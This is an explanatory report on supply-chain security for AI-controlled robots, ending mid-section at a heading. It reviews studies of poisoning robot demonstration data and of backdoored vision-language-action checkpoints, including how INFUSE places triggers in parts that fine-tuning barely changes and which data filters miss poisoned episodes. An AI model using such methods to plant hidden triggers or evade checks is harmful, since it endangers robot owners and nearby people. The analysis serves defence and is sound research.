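# Supply-Chain Security for Robots and Physical AI

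## What a robot is built from and what counts as a supply-chain compromise

Supply-chain security means making sure that the parts, programs, data and services in a product are the ones its builder meant to use, and that nobody has tampered with them on the way. Software companies have worried about this for years, and the same concern applies to robots that run on AI. A company that sells such a robot usually buys the motors and sensors, takes much of the software from open-source projects, and may start from an AI model that somebody else trained. Any of these suppliers can pass on a mistake, and an attacker who gets into one of them may reach every robot that contains its product.

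The industry has no settled name for these machines, though "physical AI" and "embodied AI" are both common. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that robots have no standard bill of materials, so each company uses its own mix of components and suppliers. General statements about "the robot supply chain" can therefore easily be wrong, and it helps to consider a specific machine.

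### One instruction, from camera to joint

The example here is a hypothetical but typical warehouse robot with a wheeled base and one arm. Based on VerWey's parts lists, the base would likely have two to four drive motors, motor controllers, wheel encoders (sensors that measure rotation), cameras, one or two laser scanners for navigation, a battery and a link to fleet-management software. The arm would add six or seven precision motors, an encoder at each joint, and brakes.

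The robot's movements come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey of 89 works, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Those parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training, and a checkpoint is a saved file of them. The warehouse company downloaded a checkpoint and fine-tuned it, which means it trained the model further on a smaller dataset of its own. The dataset consists of episodes, each a recording of one task from start to finish. Kadam and Parsa describe fine-tuning on the target robot as the default. A realistic choice of checkpoint would be π0.5, from the US start-up Physical Intelligence. Its weights have been public since September 2025, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a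 technical report on a robotics competition entry, describes it as still widely used as a base for fine-tuning.

Suppose a worker types "put the blue tote on the lower shelf". The VLA, running on the robot's onboard computer, receives this instruction along with images from the cameras and the current angle of each joint from the encoders. It is usually written as a policy π(A | o), where the observation o contains these three inputs and A is a "chunk" of actions covering the next several time steps. Chunks are useful because a large model may produce only a few outputs a second, while the arm needs commands tens of times a second.

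The chunk then passes through ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which, despite its name, is open-source software that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. One program publishes the actions on a named channel. Another receives them, computes a path that the arm can physically follow, and passes the result to a device driver, which sends it along a cable to the motor controller. The motor controller, or drive, consists of electronics and firmware, the software inside a device that controls its hardware directly. It compares the commanded position with the measured one and sets the motor current to reduce the difference. The joint turns, the cameras capture a slightly different scene, and the loop starts again.

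The robot maker's cloud service is outside this loop. The maker uses it to send updates, collect diagnostic data and manage the fleet, so the service can affect several other parts at once.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of such robots into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud-edge and data. The warehouse robot's parts fit into these layers as follows.

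| Layer | Part of the warehouse robot | Who supplies it | How it can change after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Cameras, encoders, motors, brakes | Component makers, through the robot maker | Replacement parts, new firmware |
| Physical interaction | Motor controllers | A specialist drive maker | New firmware or settings |
| System and middleware | ROS 2 and device drivers | Open-source maintainers and device makers | Package updates |
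| Algorithm and decision | The VLA | A model developer, then the buyer | A new checkpoint or more fine-tuning |
| Cloud-edge and data | Episodes for fine-tuning | The buyer's own operators, perhaps public datasets | New recordings |
| Cloud-edge and data | Update and fleet service | The robot maker and its hosting company | Whenever the maker chooses |

Most rows have a longer supply chain behind them. Upstream means nearer to the original maker of a part, and downstream means nearer to the robot's final user. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 around PaliGemma, a Google model that handles images and text, so PaliGemma and its training data are upstream of π0.5. A warehouse company that downloads one model file therefore depends on at least two model developers, though it may have heard of only one.

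There is little hard data on how many buyers know what lies upstream in their supply chains. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, reports that 78% of workshop participants said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey behind the workshop had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, in sectors from finance to defence, so the figure is weak evidence about AI buyers in general and does not measure robot buyers specifically.

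### Defining a supply-chain compromise

Security bodies agree on the main definition of a supply-chain compromise but differ on the details. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in the US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, covers the manipulation of products, or their means of delivery, before the final consumer receives them. The manipulation can involve development tools, source code, update mechanisms, factory-infected system images or parcels in transit. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, similarly refers to implants and other vulnerabilities "inserted prior to installation".

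Updates arrive long after the sale, but they can still be supply-chain compromises under a test based on timing. US-CERT's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* counts a compromised patch because the compromise took place before the patch entered the customer's network. The test therefore applies to each update at the time it is delivered.

ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets a stricter test, which requires at least two attacks, one on a supplier and then one on a customer through that supplier. Between January 2020 and July 2021, it found many incidents that people had labelled supply-chain attacks, and it accepted 24 of them. In some of the incidents it rejected, attackers had uploaded malicious packages to public software libraries, sometimes under names that imitated real components, but had not broken into a supplier.

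ENISA's wording is too narrow for the warehouse robot, whose owner would suffer the same harm from a look-alike package as from a genuine package that somebody had altered. Plexal and GCSCC do count one look-alike case, the 2022 "torchtriton" package, which imitated a component of the AI library PyTorch and stole data from the machines that installed it. ENISA's wording also does not clearly cover a supplier that is itself the attacker. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that run on large AI models, comes closer to what a robot buyer needs. Its definition covers compromised items that arrive through distribution, update or integration channels and that robots "trust and load".

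A workable definition of a supply-chain compromise is a harmful change that enters a product through a part, tool or service its builder trusted. The warehouse company is a builder as well as a customer, because it made the final version of the model by fine-tuning it. A tampered dataset that it downloaded for fine-tuning therefore falls within the definition.

### Flaws, planted changes and supplier access

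Compromise in this sense is only one way a supplier can expose a robot's owner to harm. Three such ways are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

An accidental flaw is a mistake that the supplier ships to every customer. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), a study of ten vulnerabilities in embodied AI systems, describes development ports that the manufacturer left unprotected. An attacker could use them to copy the complete firmware and modify it. The remedy is to repair the flaw, and the supplier, who need not have meant any harm, will normally want to help.

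A planted change is deliberate. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders put malicious code into an update of widely used network-management software, and the update carried it into thousands of networks. In a robot, the planted item might be altered firmware or a model backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present. The owner has to make the repair and also find out what else the intruder touched, which can be difficult. In about two-thirds of ENISA's 24 cases, the supplier either did not know or did not say how the attackers had got in.

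Supplier access is a maker's ability to reach, update or command a robot after selling it. It can exist without any mistake or intruder. The warehouse company wants updates, and remote diagnosis saves a technician's visit. But a dishonest employee, a thief with the maker's passwords, or a government able to give the maker orders could use the same channel. Some import restrictions are a response to that last risk. Gong and colleagues report research showing that telemetry (the automatic sending of operating data), update and cloud services on deployed robots can expose sensitive information or give an attacker a way in. An owner deals with supplier access by limiting it, for instance by approving each update before it installs.

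These categories overlap. Supplier access can deliver a planted change, and a flaw may be an accident or may only look like one. ENISA describes vulnerabilities that people first thought were planted and later recognised as errors; a careful attacker would want a planted flaw to be mistaken for an error. Feng and colleagues make a related point about safety, which traditionally deals with random faults, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. A laser scanner can miss an obstacle because of an attacker's light pulse or an unlucky reflection. The collision is the same either way, although intent matters a great deal to the investigation afterwards.

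### Five terms for checking a part

Integrity means an item has not changed since a stated point, such as the moment its maker released it. Authenticity means the item comes from the party named as its source. Provenance is a record of where an item came from and how its makers produced it.

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash, so the buyer can detect changes by comparing the hash of a download with the one the publisher posted. A digital signature also indicates who published the file. The publisher produces it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

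A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, and a valid signature shows only that somebody used the right secret key on this exact file. A checkpoint can pass both checks and still be dangerous. Once the warehouse company fine-tunes π0.5, the weights change, so the original publisher's hash and signature no longer match the file that drives the arm. The company would have to sign the new file itself and keep its own record of how it was made.

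### Four hard cases

The first case is an old library with a known flaw that the warehouse company never patched. If an attacker uses the flaw to break into the robot, the weakness came through the supply chain, but nobody planted it, so the case belongs with accidental flaws. ENISA applied the same reasoning to attackers who spent three years exploiting outdated installations of Centreon, a monitoring program, at French IT providers. The agency did not count this as a supply-chain attack because no one had compromised Centreon itself. The library case would become a supply-chain compromise if the attacker used the same flaw to enter the library maintainer's systems and alter the next release.

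Undisclosed telemetry is harder to classify because the classification depends on whether the robot maker knew about it. If the maker designed the robot to send camera images back to the company and left this out of the manual, the product is as its builder intended, and the issue is one of supplier access and honesty. If code inside a purchased camera module sends the same images without the robot maker's knowledge, this meets the definition of a supply-chain compromise, because something harmful has entered the product through a part its builder trusted.

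The theft of a signing key is at first an attack on the supplier alone, since no robot has been changed. ENISA lists certificates and signing processes among the supplier assets that attackers target. If the thief uses the key to sign malicious firmware, a robot's signature check will accept it because the key is genuine. Once a robot installs the firmware, the compromise is complete and meets both ENISA's strict test and the looser one.

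The last case is a misleading sticker on the warehouse wall. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies an attack by the first trust boundary the attacker crosses, whatever happens afterward. If the camera correctly reads words on the sticker and the model wrongly treats them as an order, the attack enters through the scene. If the sticker carries a pattern that corrupts the image itself, the attack enters through the sensor. Both are attacks on a running robot whose supply chain may be uncompromised. But if somebody had trained the downloaded checkpoint to misbehave when it sees that sticker, the paper's rule would assign the attack to the supply chain, because the harmful influence entered before deployment and the sticker only triggers it. An investigator cannot tell which of these happened by examining the sticker alone.

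### Why movement raises the stakes

Much of this would apply to an accounting program, but a robot can do damage before anyone has had a chance to look at its output. A collision or a dropped load cannot be rolled back like a bad database entry. Feng and colleagues observe that physical dynamics can amplify a failure in perception, planning or control before anything corrects it. If the VLA produces a new chunk three times a second and the base is rolling at 1.5 metres a second, the robot covers about half a metre between chunks. Liu and colleagues point out that errors also build on each other, because a slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees, and that changes the next movement.

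Switching a robot off isn't always safe either. An arm that loses power while holding a crate may drop it unless its brakes hold, and a mobile base that stops in an aisle may block an exit or a forklift's path. Liu and colleagues therefore class deliberately freezing a robot as itself an attack. Designers of safety functions, which are meant to prevent injury, have to decide what "safe" means for each machine at each moment. If a defence stops the robot at every doubtful signal, an attacker can easily use it to stop the robot.

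A hundred warehouse robots that share a checkpoint, a firmware version and an update service can all fail at the same time, whereas a worn bearing affects only one robot. How far a problem spreads beyond one owner depends on how widely the part is used. VerWey describes a fragmented hardware market in which suppliers make many different products for different robots, which probably limits how many robots a single bad motor controller can affect. A popular checkpoint or ROS 2 package has no such limit. Sharing components also makes repair faster, because one corrected update can reach every robot, provided that the update service itself is not suspect.

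## Poisoned training data

Training adjusts a VLA's weights until it imitates the actions in the recorded episodes, whether those actions are good or bad. Anyone who can add or alter episodes can therefore change how the warehouse robot moves without touching its software, an attack called data poisoning. The robot attacks in this section all took place in laboratories or simulators. Liu and colleagues, whose survey covers 58 attack records, warn that the number of papers on a threat reflects research interest, not how often the threat occurs.

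### Where robot data come from

Most demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while software records the camera images, joint positions and commands. With cheap equipment, the operator moves a small "leader" arm and a second arm copies it. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source robot-learning library of that name and puts the cost of one popular arm, the SO-100 or SO-101, at about €225. Each recorded demonstration, or episode, is stored as video, numbers and a line of text naming the task. The operator can tamper with it, and so can anyone who can edit the files before training.

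Many operators publish their recordings. By September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format, and model developers use them. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a training set of 38,059 episodes from 1,222 public datasets by 377 users. One upload can end up in models whose developers don't know the uploader.

Training data also comes from simulators. LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, contains 50 human demonstrations of each task. Scripts can also generate episodes without a human, and an altered script or scene file would put the same change into every episode made with it.

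Some companies collect data for others to train on. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) documents video, filmed from the worker's viewpoint, that a firm called Hub Labs is releasing in instalments toward a total of 100,000 hours. Users of such data rely on camera wearers and annotators they will never meet, and have to check each new instalment.

Finally, robots already at work produce logs that can become training data. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) presents 3,718 real-robot episodes. Trained models controlled the robot in 3,118 of them, and human operators did in the other 600. The models failed in 73.4% of their runs, and the dataset labels each outcome so that developers can treat failures differently from successes. By changing those labels, an attacker could teach a robot to copy its own mistakes without altering any video.

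### Poor data and planted triggers

Poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to do harm. Clumsy demonstrations, wrong task names and badly aligned cameras also make a model worse, but they aren't poisoning when they are accidental. A single bad episode may look the same in either case.

The effect of poisoning matters more to a defender than its appearance. Some poisoned data simply degrade the model, and ordinary testing will show that the robot has become worse at its job. Other poisoned data create a model backdoor. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, define a backdoor by two conditions, which in simplified form are:

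- P(f(x) ≠ y) ≤ σ
- P(f(x + τ) = y′) ≥ γ

Here f is the poisoned model, x a normal input, y the correct action, τ the trigger and y′ the action the attacker wants. The attacker needs a small σ, so that the robot appears to work normally, and a γ close to 1, so that the trigger works reliably. A buyer who tests the robot on normal tasks checks only the first condition.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists text, patches of pixels, physical objects and states of the robot itself as possible triggers. When triggered, the robot may act aimlessly, serve a goal of the attacker's or drift gradually off course.

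### Three episodes among 323

The clearest test on a physical robot is a small study by Bühler and Schutera (2026), *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They recorded 400 episodes in which an SO-101 arm picked up a Lego brick and placed it on a black square, using 320 for training and holding back 80. They fine-tuned a public checkpoint of smolVLA, a small VLA, on the clean episodes to create a shared base. They then trained three versions of that base further, with zero, one or three poisoned episodes added. Each poisoned episode paired a made-up trigger word with a single fixed arm position and a frozen camera image.

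Each version then attempted the task 120 times, for 360 attempts in total. The researchers used three instructions, each in four forms: without the trigger word, and with it at the beginning, middle or end. An attempt succeeded if the brick was on the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes added to 320 clean ones | Success on clean instructions | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
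| None | About 50% | 27.8% |
| One | About 50% | 6.7% |
| Three | About 50% | 0% |

The unpoisoned model was never trained on the trigger word, yet adding the word cut its success rate from about 50% to 27.8%. Bühler and Schutera suggest that the model may handle unfamiliar wording poorly in general. Whatever the reason, the poison's effect should be measured as a fall to zero from 27.8% rather than from 50%, which makes it smaller.

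A second measurement supports the three-episode result. The researchers compared the joint angles each model predicted with those in the 80 held-back episodes, on a scale where 1 is best. With one poisoned episode and the trigger word present, the score was 0.94, the same as for clean instructions, so the arm still moved roughly correctly but usually failed to finish the task. With three, the score dropped to 0.17 and the arm went to the fixed position. Confusion over an unfamiliar word would be unlikely to produce that particular pose. The trigger also worked in the middle and at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned episodes had it only at the start.

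The single-episode result is weaker because only one model was trained on each dataset, and two training runs on the same data can produce different results. The reassuring figure of 50% is also rough, because 30 attempts per version are too few to rule out a loss of ten percentage points.

### Changing the goal and opening the gripper

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the robot carry out a different task, a less crude result than freezing its arm. The trigger in their attack, GoBA, is an ordinary-looking object in the scene. They recorded extra LIBERO demonstrations in which the arm picked up that object and put it in a set place, while the written instruction still named something else. They added these demonstrations to the training data and needed no access to the model.

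*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets a single action, opening the gripper, which makes the robot drop whatever it is holding. Its strictest measure counts an attack as successful only if the gripper opens within 0.05 seconds of simulated time after the trigger appears. The table gives its results beside GoBA's, where success means the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Attack | Test | Poisoned share of episodes | Attack success rate |
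|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA (Zhou and colleagues) | π0, simulation | 10% | 97.0% |
| GoBA | OpenVLA, simulation | 10% | 58.4% |
| GoBA | Separate comparison of poisoning rates, simulation | 10%, 2%, 1% | 84.9%, 66.5%, 22.9% |
| DropVLA (Xu and colleagues) | Visual trigger, simulation | 5%, 1.25%, 0.31% | 99.7%, 99.8%, 98.7% |
| DropVLA | Text trigger, simulation | 5%, 1.25%, 0.31% | 100%, 66.7%, 31.2% |
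| DropVLA | Visual trigger, physical arm | 4% | 20% |

Neither attack did much harm to normal performance. An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on the measure used. Under GoBA, OpenVLA completed the attacker's goal in 58.4% of runs but failed at its original task in about 99%. A paper that counted every failure as a success for the attacker would report about 99%.

The lowest poisoning rate in DropVLA, 0.31% of 432 episodes, is about one episode. At that rate, the attack worked almost every time with a visual trigger. With a text trigger, its success rate averaged 31.2% across three training runs with a standard deviation of 53 points, so it must have worked nearly perfectly in one run and hardly at all in the other two. Bühler and Schutera also used a text trigger, and one poisoned episode in their 321 is also 0.31%, so repeating their single-episode test could well give a different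 result.

The attack probably did poorly on the physical arm because the trigger object, though still on the table, shifted position in the camera image as the robot moved. In simulation, moving the visual trigger to the centre of the image had cut the attack's success rate on one model from 99.5% to 0.5%. An attacker might overcome this by recording more varied examples, but would presumably need more of them.

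### Fixed number or fixed share?

The risk to large datasets depends on how the number of poisoned episodes an attack needs grows with the size of the dataset. If a dataset has N clean episodes and M poisoned ones, the poisoned share is M / (N + M). An attack might need a certain share, in which case M must grow in proportion to N, or it might need a certain number of poisoned episodes, in which case M can stay the same however large N becomes.

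Bühler and Schutera's three poisoned episodes made up roughly 1% of their training set. If an attack needs the same share of a larger dataset, they calculate that poisoning a LeRobot community collection of 22,900 episodes would take about 230. If a fixed number is enough, three might do, or 0.013% of the collection. The difference grows with the size of the dataset. Cadene and colleagues count almost 137,000 public episodes for the SO-100 and SO-101 arms alone, and 1% of those would be nearly 1,370.

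Evidence that poisoning takes a near-constant number of samples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack. The reason may be that clean examples never contain the trigger, so they do little to teach a model to ignore it.

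The robot experiment can't confirm this, because its clean data stayed at 320 episodes throughout. The number and share of poisoned episodes therefore rose together, and either could explain the result. The language-model experiments separated the two, but there are several reasons to doubt that 250 documents, or any similar fixed number, applies to robots.

One difference is that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their models on each example once, whereas robot developers often go through a small dataset many times. If Bühler and Schutera had kept the same number of training steps but used 22,900 episodes, their model would have trained on each poisoned episode about 70 times less often. A developer who keeps the number of training steps fixed might therefore weaken the poison by adding clean data, even if its effect depends on the number of times the model trains on poisoned examples.

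The units differ too. Episodes in the community collection average about 460 frames, so three of them give a model nearly 1,400 frames to imitate. Whether these count as three examples or 1,400 depends on how much the frames vary, and they hardly vary in a frozen video.

Complicated behaviour also seems to need more examples, a possibility that Souly and colleagues left open. Opening a gripper changes one number in the robot's command, whereas moving the wrong object requires the robot to approach, grasp, lift, carry and release it, correcting itself along the way. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GoBA on four VLAs with 1% poisoned data. The robots failed at their original task in 73% to 94% of runs, depending on the model, but completed the attacker's task in only 8% to 17%. They nearly always approached the trigger object and went wrong later. Huang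 and colleagues raised completion to 78.2% with a method that also requires control of the training process, which an attacker who only uploads data does not have.

They also found that clean and poisoned examples often pull the weights in opposing directions. In ordinary mixed training, this happened in 68% of their comparisons. Clean data may therefore counteract the poison, at least when the planted behaviour is a whole task.

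The number of tasks may also matter. In GoBA's experiments, a poisoning rate of 2% put one poisoned demonstration in each of the ten tasks. At 1%, only half the tasks had one, and the trigger worked only on those. An attacker who wanted to affect every task in a varied dataset might need at least one poisoned episode per task, so the number would depend on how many tasks there are rather than on the size of the dataset. But DropVLA's visual trigger, planted in one group of LIBERO tasks, worked 96% of the time in another group with no poisoned episodes. A trigger for a simple action apparently transfers to new tasks more easily than one for a new goal.

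It is prudent to assume that a handful of poisoned episodes in a small fine-tuning set like the warehouse company's can plant a simple behaviour in the model. Whether a handful is enough in a collection of tens of thousands of episodes is an open question. A useful experiment would keep the poisoned episodes and the number of passes through the data constant while increasing the clean data a hundredfold.

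### What checks on the data would miss

Knowing who contributed each episode discourages casual sabotage and lets a developer remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. But an attacker can use a stolen account that the developer trusts, and an honest contributor may pass on files that somebody else altered. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they say researchers have studied this route less.

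Limiting how much data each person may contribute helps only if an attack needs more data than the limit allows. The 377 users behind the MolmoAct2 set supplied about 100 episodes each on average. If an attack needs 1% of the data, the attacker must produce 381 episodes, nearly as many as four average users supplied, and a limit would make this harder. If an attack needs only three episodes, they would fit easily inside one ordinary upload, which a limit would allow. A signed record of where each dataset came from would at least help investigators after an attack.

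Reviewing the episodes catches crude attacks. Anyone who opened Bühler and Schutera's poisoned recordings would see a still image and unchanging arm commands. Automatic filters can do some of this reviewing, but developers have mostly built them to find poor data. *MolmoAct2* describes checks for broken files, evaluation data and unsuitable licences, followed by a quality score based on three sampled episodes per dataset. The datasets that passed have 31 episodes on average, so a random sample of three would have about a one-in-ten chance of including a single poisoned episode.

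Zhou and colleagues tested a filter against their own attack. The filter flagged episodes where the arm finished in an unusual place. It separated clean from poisoned demonstrations perfectly when the attacker had chosen a new destination, but it was useless when the robot took the wrong object to the usual destination. Its accuracy in that case was 82.5%, the same as if it had removed nothing. Even the successful version relied on all the clean episodes ending in one known spot, which is rarely true of a large mixed collection. In a set like *Rollout then Recycle*, most of the model runs are failures, so unusual end positions are common.

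A reviewer who checked only the recorded actions would miss some attacks. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports an experiment on a simple driving policy. The recorded actions were all correct, and the attacker only added a small coloured patch to some images where the driver was already accelerating. With 2.31% of the dataset altered, the patch made the policy accelerate almost every time. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the robot's starting position as the trigger, so a reviewer who looked only for strange words or objects would miss it too.

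Rewriting task descriptions can remove text triggers. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes using a vision-language model to rewrite contributors' descriptions as short sentences that begin with a verb. The purpose was clarity, but the rewriting would probably also delete a nonsense word used as a trigger. The bad actions would remain in the data, now paired with a normal instruction, and might make the model slightly worse at everything. Visual triggers would be unaffected. Xu and colleagues propose a filter that gives less weight to rare or near-identical episodes with safety-critical actions at critical moments. An attacker could vary the recordings to avoid it, and the filter might discard legitimate demonstrations of unusual situations, which a robot needs.

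Testing on trusted data held back from training is a good way to detect general degradation. The warehouse company could train with and without a suspect dataset and compare the results on episodes it had recorded itself. This test is little help in finding a backdoor, because trusted episodes don't contain the trigger. Bühler and Schutera's three models scored about the same on their 80 held-back episodes when the instructions were clean.

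Trusted data also provide the examples of normal behaviour that runtime detectors such as *TMT* (2026) need, and a developer can finish training on trusted episodes to try to weaken a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly reduced one backdoor's success, and the size of the reduction depended on how the poison had been introduced. The company could also fine-tune only on its own recordings, but that would not remove a backdoor already in the checkpoint it downloaded.

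A small buyer can watch all of its training data, which is one advantage it has over a large developer. The 320 clean training episodes in the Lego experiment last 80 minutes. The 184 hours in the MolmoAct2 set would take one person 23 working days to watch, and 100,000 hours of video would take about 50 years.

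## Backdoored control models and how far they can be detected

Somebody who poisons a public dataset has to hope that a developer will train on it. An attacker who trains and publishes a whole checkpoint has much more control, because they choose the data, the training method and the weights to change. The warehouse company would download the result as an ordinary model file. The harmful behaviour would lie in the same billions of numbers that make the robot work, so a virus scanner would have no malicious program to find. (Model files that also run code are a separate problem.)

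### A backdoor that has to survive the buyer

Two conditions defined a backdoor in the discussion of poisoned data: normal behaviour on ordinary inputs and altered behaviour on triggered ones. They are enough to harm a buyer who runs a checkpoint exactly as published. The warehouse company fine-tunes its checkpoint first, which changes the weights and might erase the backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, therefore add a third condition. It concerns fᵤ, the model that results when a user fine-tunes the attacker's version on clean data. The backdoor is persistent if

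fᵤ(x′) = y*

for every input x′ that contains the trigger, where y* is the action the attacker wants.

*BadVLA* (2025) presents an early attack that meets the first two conditions. It assumes that the attacker runs the training, as a company selling training services would. The attacker first alters the perception module, which turns camera images into internal signals, so that images with the trigger produce very different signals while other images keep their usual ones. This lowered the similarity between the signals for clean and triggered images from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The attacker then freezes this module and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations alone. The part that chooses actions never learns to handle the unusual signals, so the robot moves incorrectly when the trigger appears.

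In the LIBERO simulator, the attack worked with a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. Its average success rate was between 96% and 98%, depending on the trigger, and the robot still completed at least 93% of its tasks when no trigger was present. In triggered runs, the arm set off normally, gradually left its path and missed the object. The attacker could make the robot fail but could not choose what it did instead.

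### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Researchers disagree about whether BadVLA meets the third condition. *BadVLA* reports that it does, since models backdoored on one group of LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned on other groups still showed ASRs of 71% to 100% on the new tasks. After clean fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues measured average ASRs of only 31.7% on the model OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5. The two tests started from different training data, and the answer probably depends on which parts of the model a buyer trains and for how long. For example, a buyer who froze the perception module would leave BadVLA's changes to it intact.

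INFUSE, an attack designed by Zhou and colleagues, targets the third condition. They fine-tuned clean models for several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The vision and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's joint positions and produce its actions. They then planted the backdoor only in the parts that had barely changed.

The way training works explains most of this difference. In its simplest form, each training step changes a weight w by

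Δw = −η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's error on the training examples and η is a small number that sets the step size. A weight barely moves if changing it would do little to reduce the error. The vision and language parts of a base model have already learned from huge collections of images and text, so they can pick out a tote or interpret "lower shelf" without much adjustment. The action parts have to suit one particular arm, with its own joints and gripper, and they take most of the correction. Since the buyer's data also lack the trigger, fine-tuning can damage the backdoor only as a side effect of these changes.

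A tiny average change per weight can still add up across billions of weights, so Zhou and colleagues also compared the signals each part of the model produced before and after fine-tuning. Their most convincing evidence comes from planting the backdoor in different places. After clean fine-tuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the stable parts, 42.2% when it was spread through the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most.

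Zhou and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for unusually static parts of a model, but clean models have static parts too, so these alone would not reveal tampering. They also tried resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules, which lowered the attack success rate only to 90.4%. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of repair on INFUSE and got a lower average rate, 60.1%. The rate ranged from 20.9% on one group of tasks to 98.9% on another, and a buyer could not know in advance which to expect.

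### What a 79.8% success rate measures

Zhou and colleagues also tried INFUSE on a physical Franka arm, with a backdoored version of OpenVLA that they had fine-tuned on clean data. The arm had to knock objects over, cover them with a towel and put them in a box. INFUSE had an average ASR of 79.8%, against 36.6% for BadVLA. These figures come from a formula that both papers use:

ASR = min(1, (1 − SRᵃ₁/SRᶜ₁) × SRᵃ₀/SRᶜ₀) × 100%

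SR is the share of runs in which the robot completes its task. The subscripts a and c stand for the attacked and clean models, and 1 and 0 for runs with and without the trigger. The first factor is the share of normal success that is lost when the trigger is present. The second factor reduces the score if the backdoor has made the robot worse at ordinary work.

On LIBERO-Spatial, one of four groups of simulated tasks, the clean model succeeded in 96.9% of runs without the trigger object and 96.2% with it. The model backdoored with INFUSE succeeded in 95.6% of runs without the trigger object and 2.0% with it. Its attack success rate (ASR) was therefore (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or about 96.6%.

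This number measures task failure, not how much control the attacker has over the robot. An arm that freezes, one that misses a cup by a centimetre and one that swings into a bystander all count equally.

The robot's low success rate also limits what the physical-arm test shows. The clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks. The INFUSE model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. That large relative drop shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning and work through a real camera, but a test on a robot reliable enough for warehouse use would be more informative.

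Other researchers calculate ASR differently. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compares many attacks on the same tasks, counts every failed run as a successful attack when the attack is meant to disrupt the robot. Fu and colleagues use the share of the model's own normal success that the trigger removes. The table applies all three methods to Zhou and colleagues' figures.

| How ASR is calculated | INFUSE, LIBERO-Spatial | INFUSE, physical arm, knocking objects over | Clean model, same physical task |
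|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a clean model | 96.6% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Share of the model's own success lost | 97.9% | 81.8% | 2.2% |
| Every failed run | 98.0% | 92.0% | 55.0% |

Whether every failure counts as a successful attack hardly matters for a capable robot in a simulator. On the physical arm, counting every failure would give a model that nobody had attacked an "attack success" of 55%. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure.

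### Making the robot do something in particular

A thief who wants a warehouse robot to carry a certain box to a certain door needs more control over it than a vandal who only wants it to fail. Li and colleagues built an attack called BackdoorVLA to find out how hard such control is to achieve. The attack aims to make the model carry out a long, preselected sequence of actions when a chosen object is in the scene and a chosen word is in the instruction. The researchers poisoned 4% of the demonstrations and counted a run as a success only if the robot reproduced that sequence.

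BackdoorVLA succeeded in an average of 58.4% of triggered runs across three VLAs and four groups of LIBERO tasks. Its average was 28.07% on LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer and more varied. BadVLA, which only has to make the robot fail, scored between 96% and 100% on the same tasks.

Part of the difference comes from the limits of the models. SpatialVLA, one of the three models, completed only 19% of its ordinary LIBERO-10 tasks, so it is unsurprising that it completed the attacker's tasks in only 21% of runs. OpenVLA is a better test because it completed 76.6% of its ordinary tasks, yet it completed only 19.2% of the attacker's. Controlling a robot over a long task therefore seems harder than disrupting it.

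The rate can exceed 28%, though. With the trigger word alone, OpenVLA's rate on LIBERO-10 rose from 19.2% to 47%, perhaps because the model learns one cue more easily than a combination of two. Poisoning 10% of the demonstrations instead of 4% raised the rate to 49.4%. On a physical arm, BackdoorVLA produced the attacker's sequence in half of the triggered runs, and the robot completed 60% of its ordinary runs. As robots become more capable, attacks that plant a long task will probably succeed more often too.

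### Small errors between camera images

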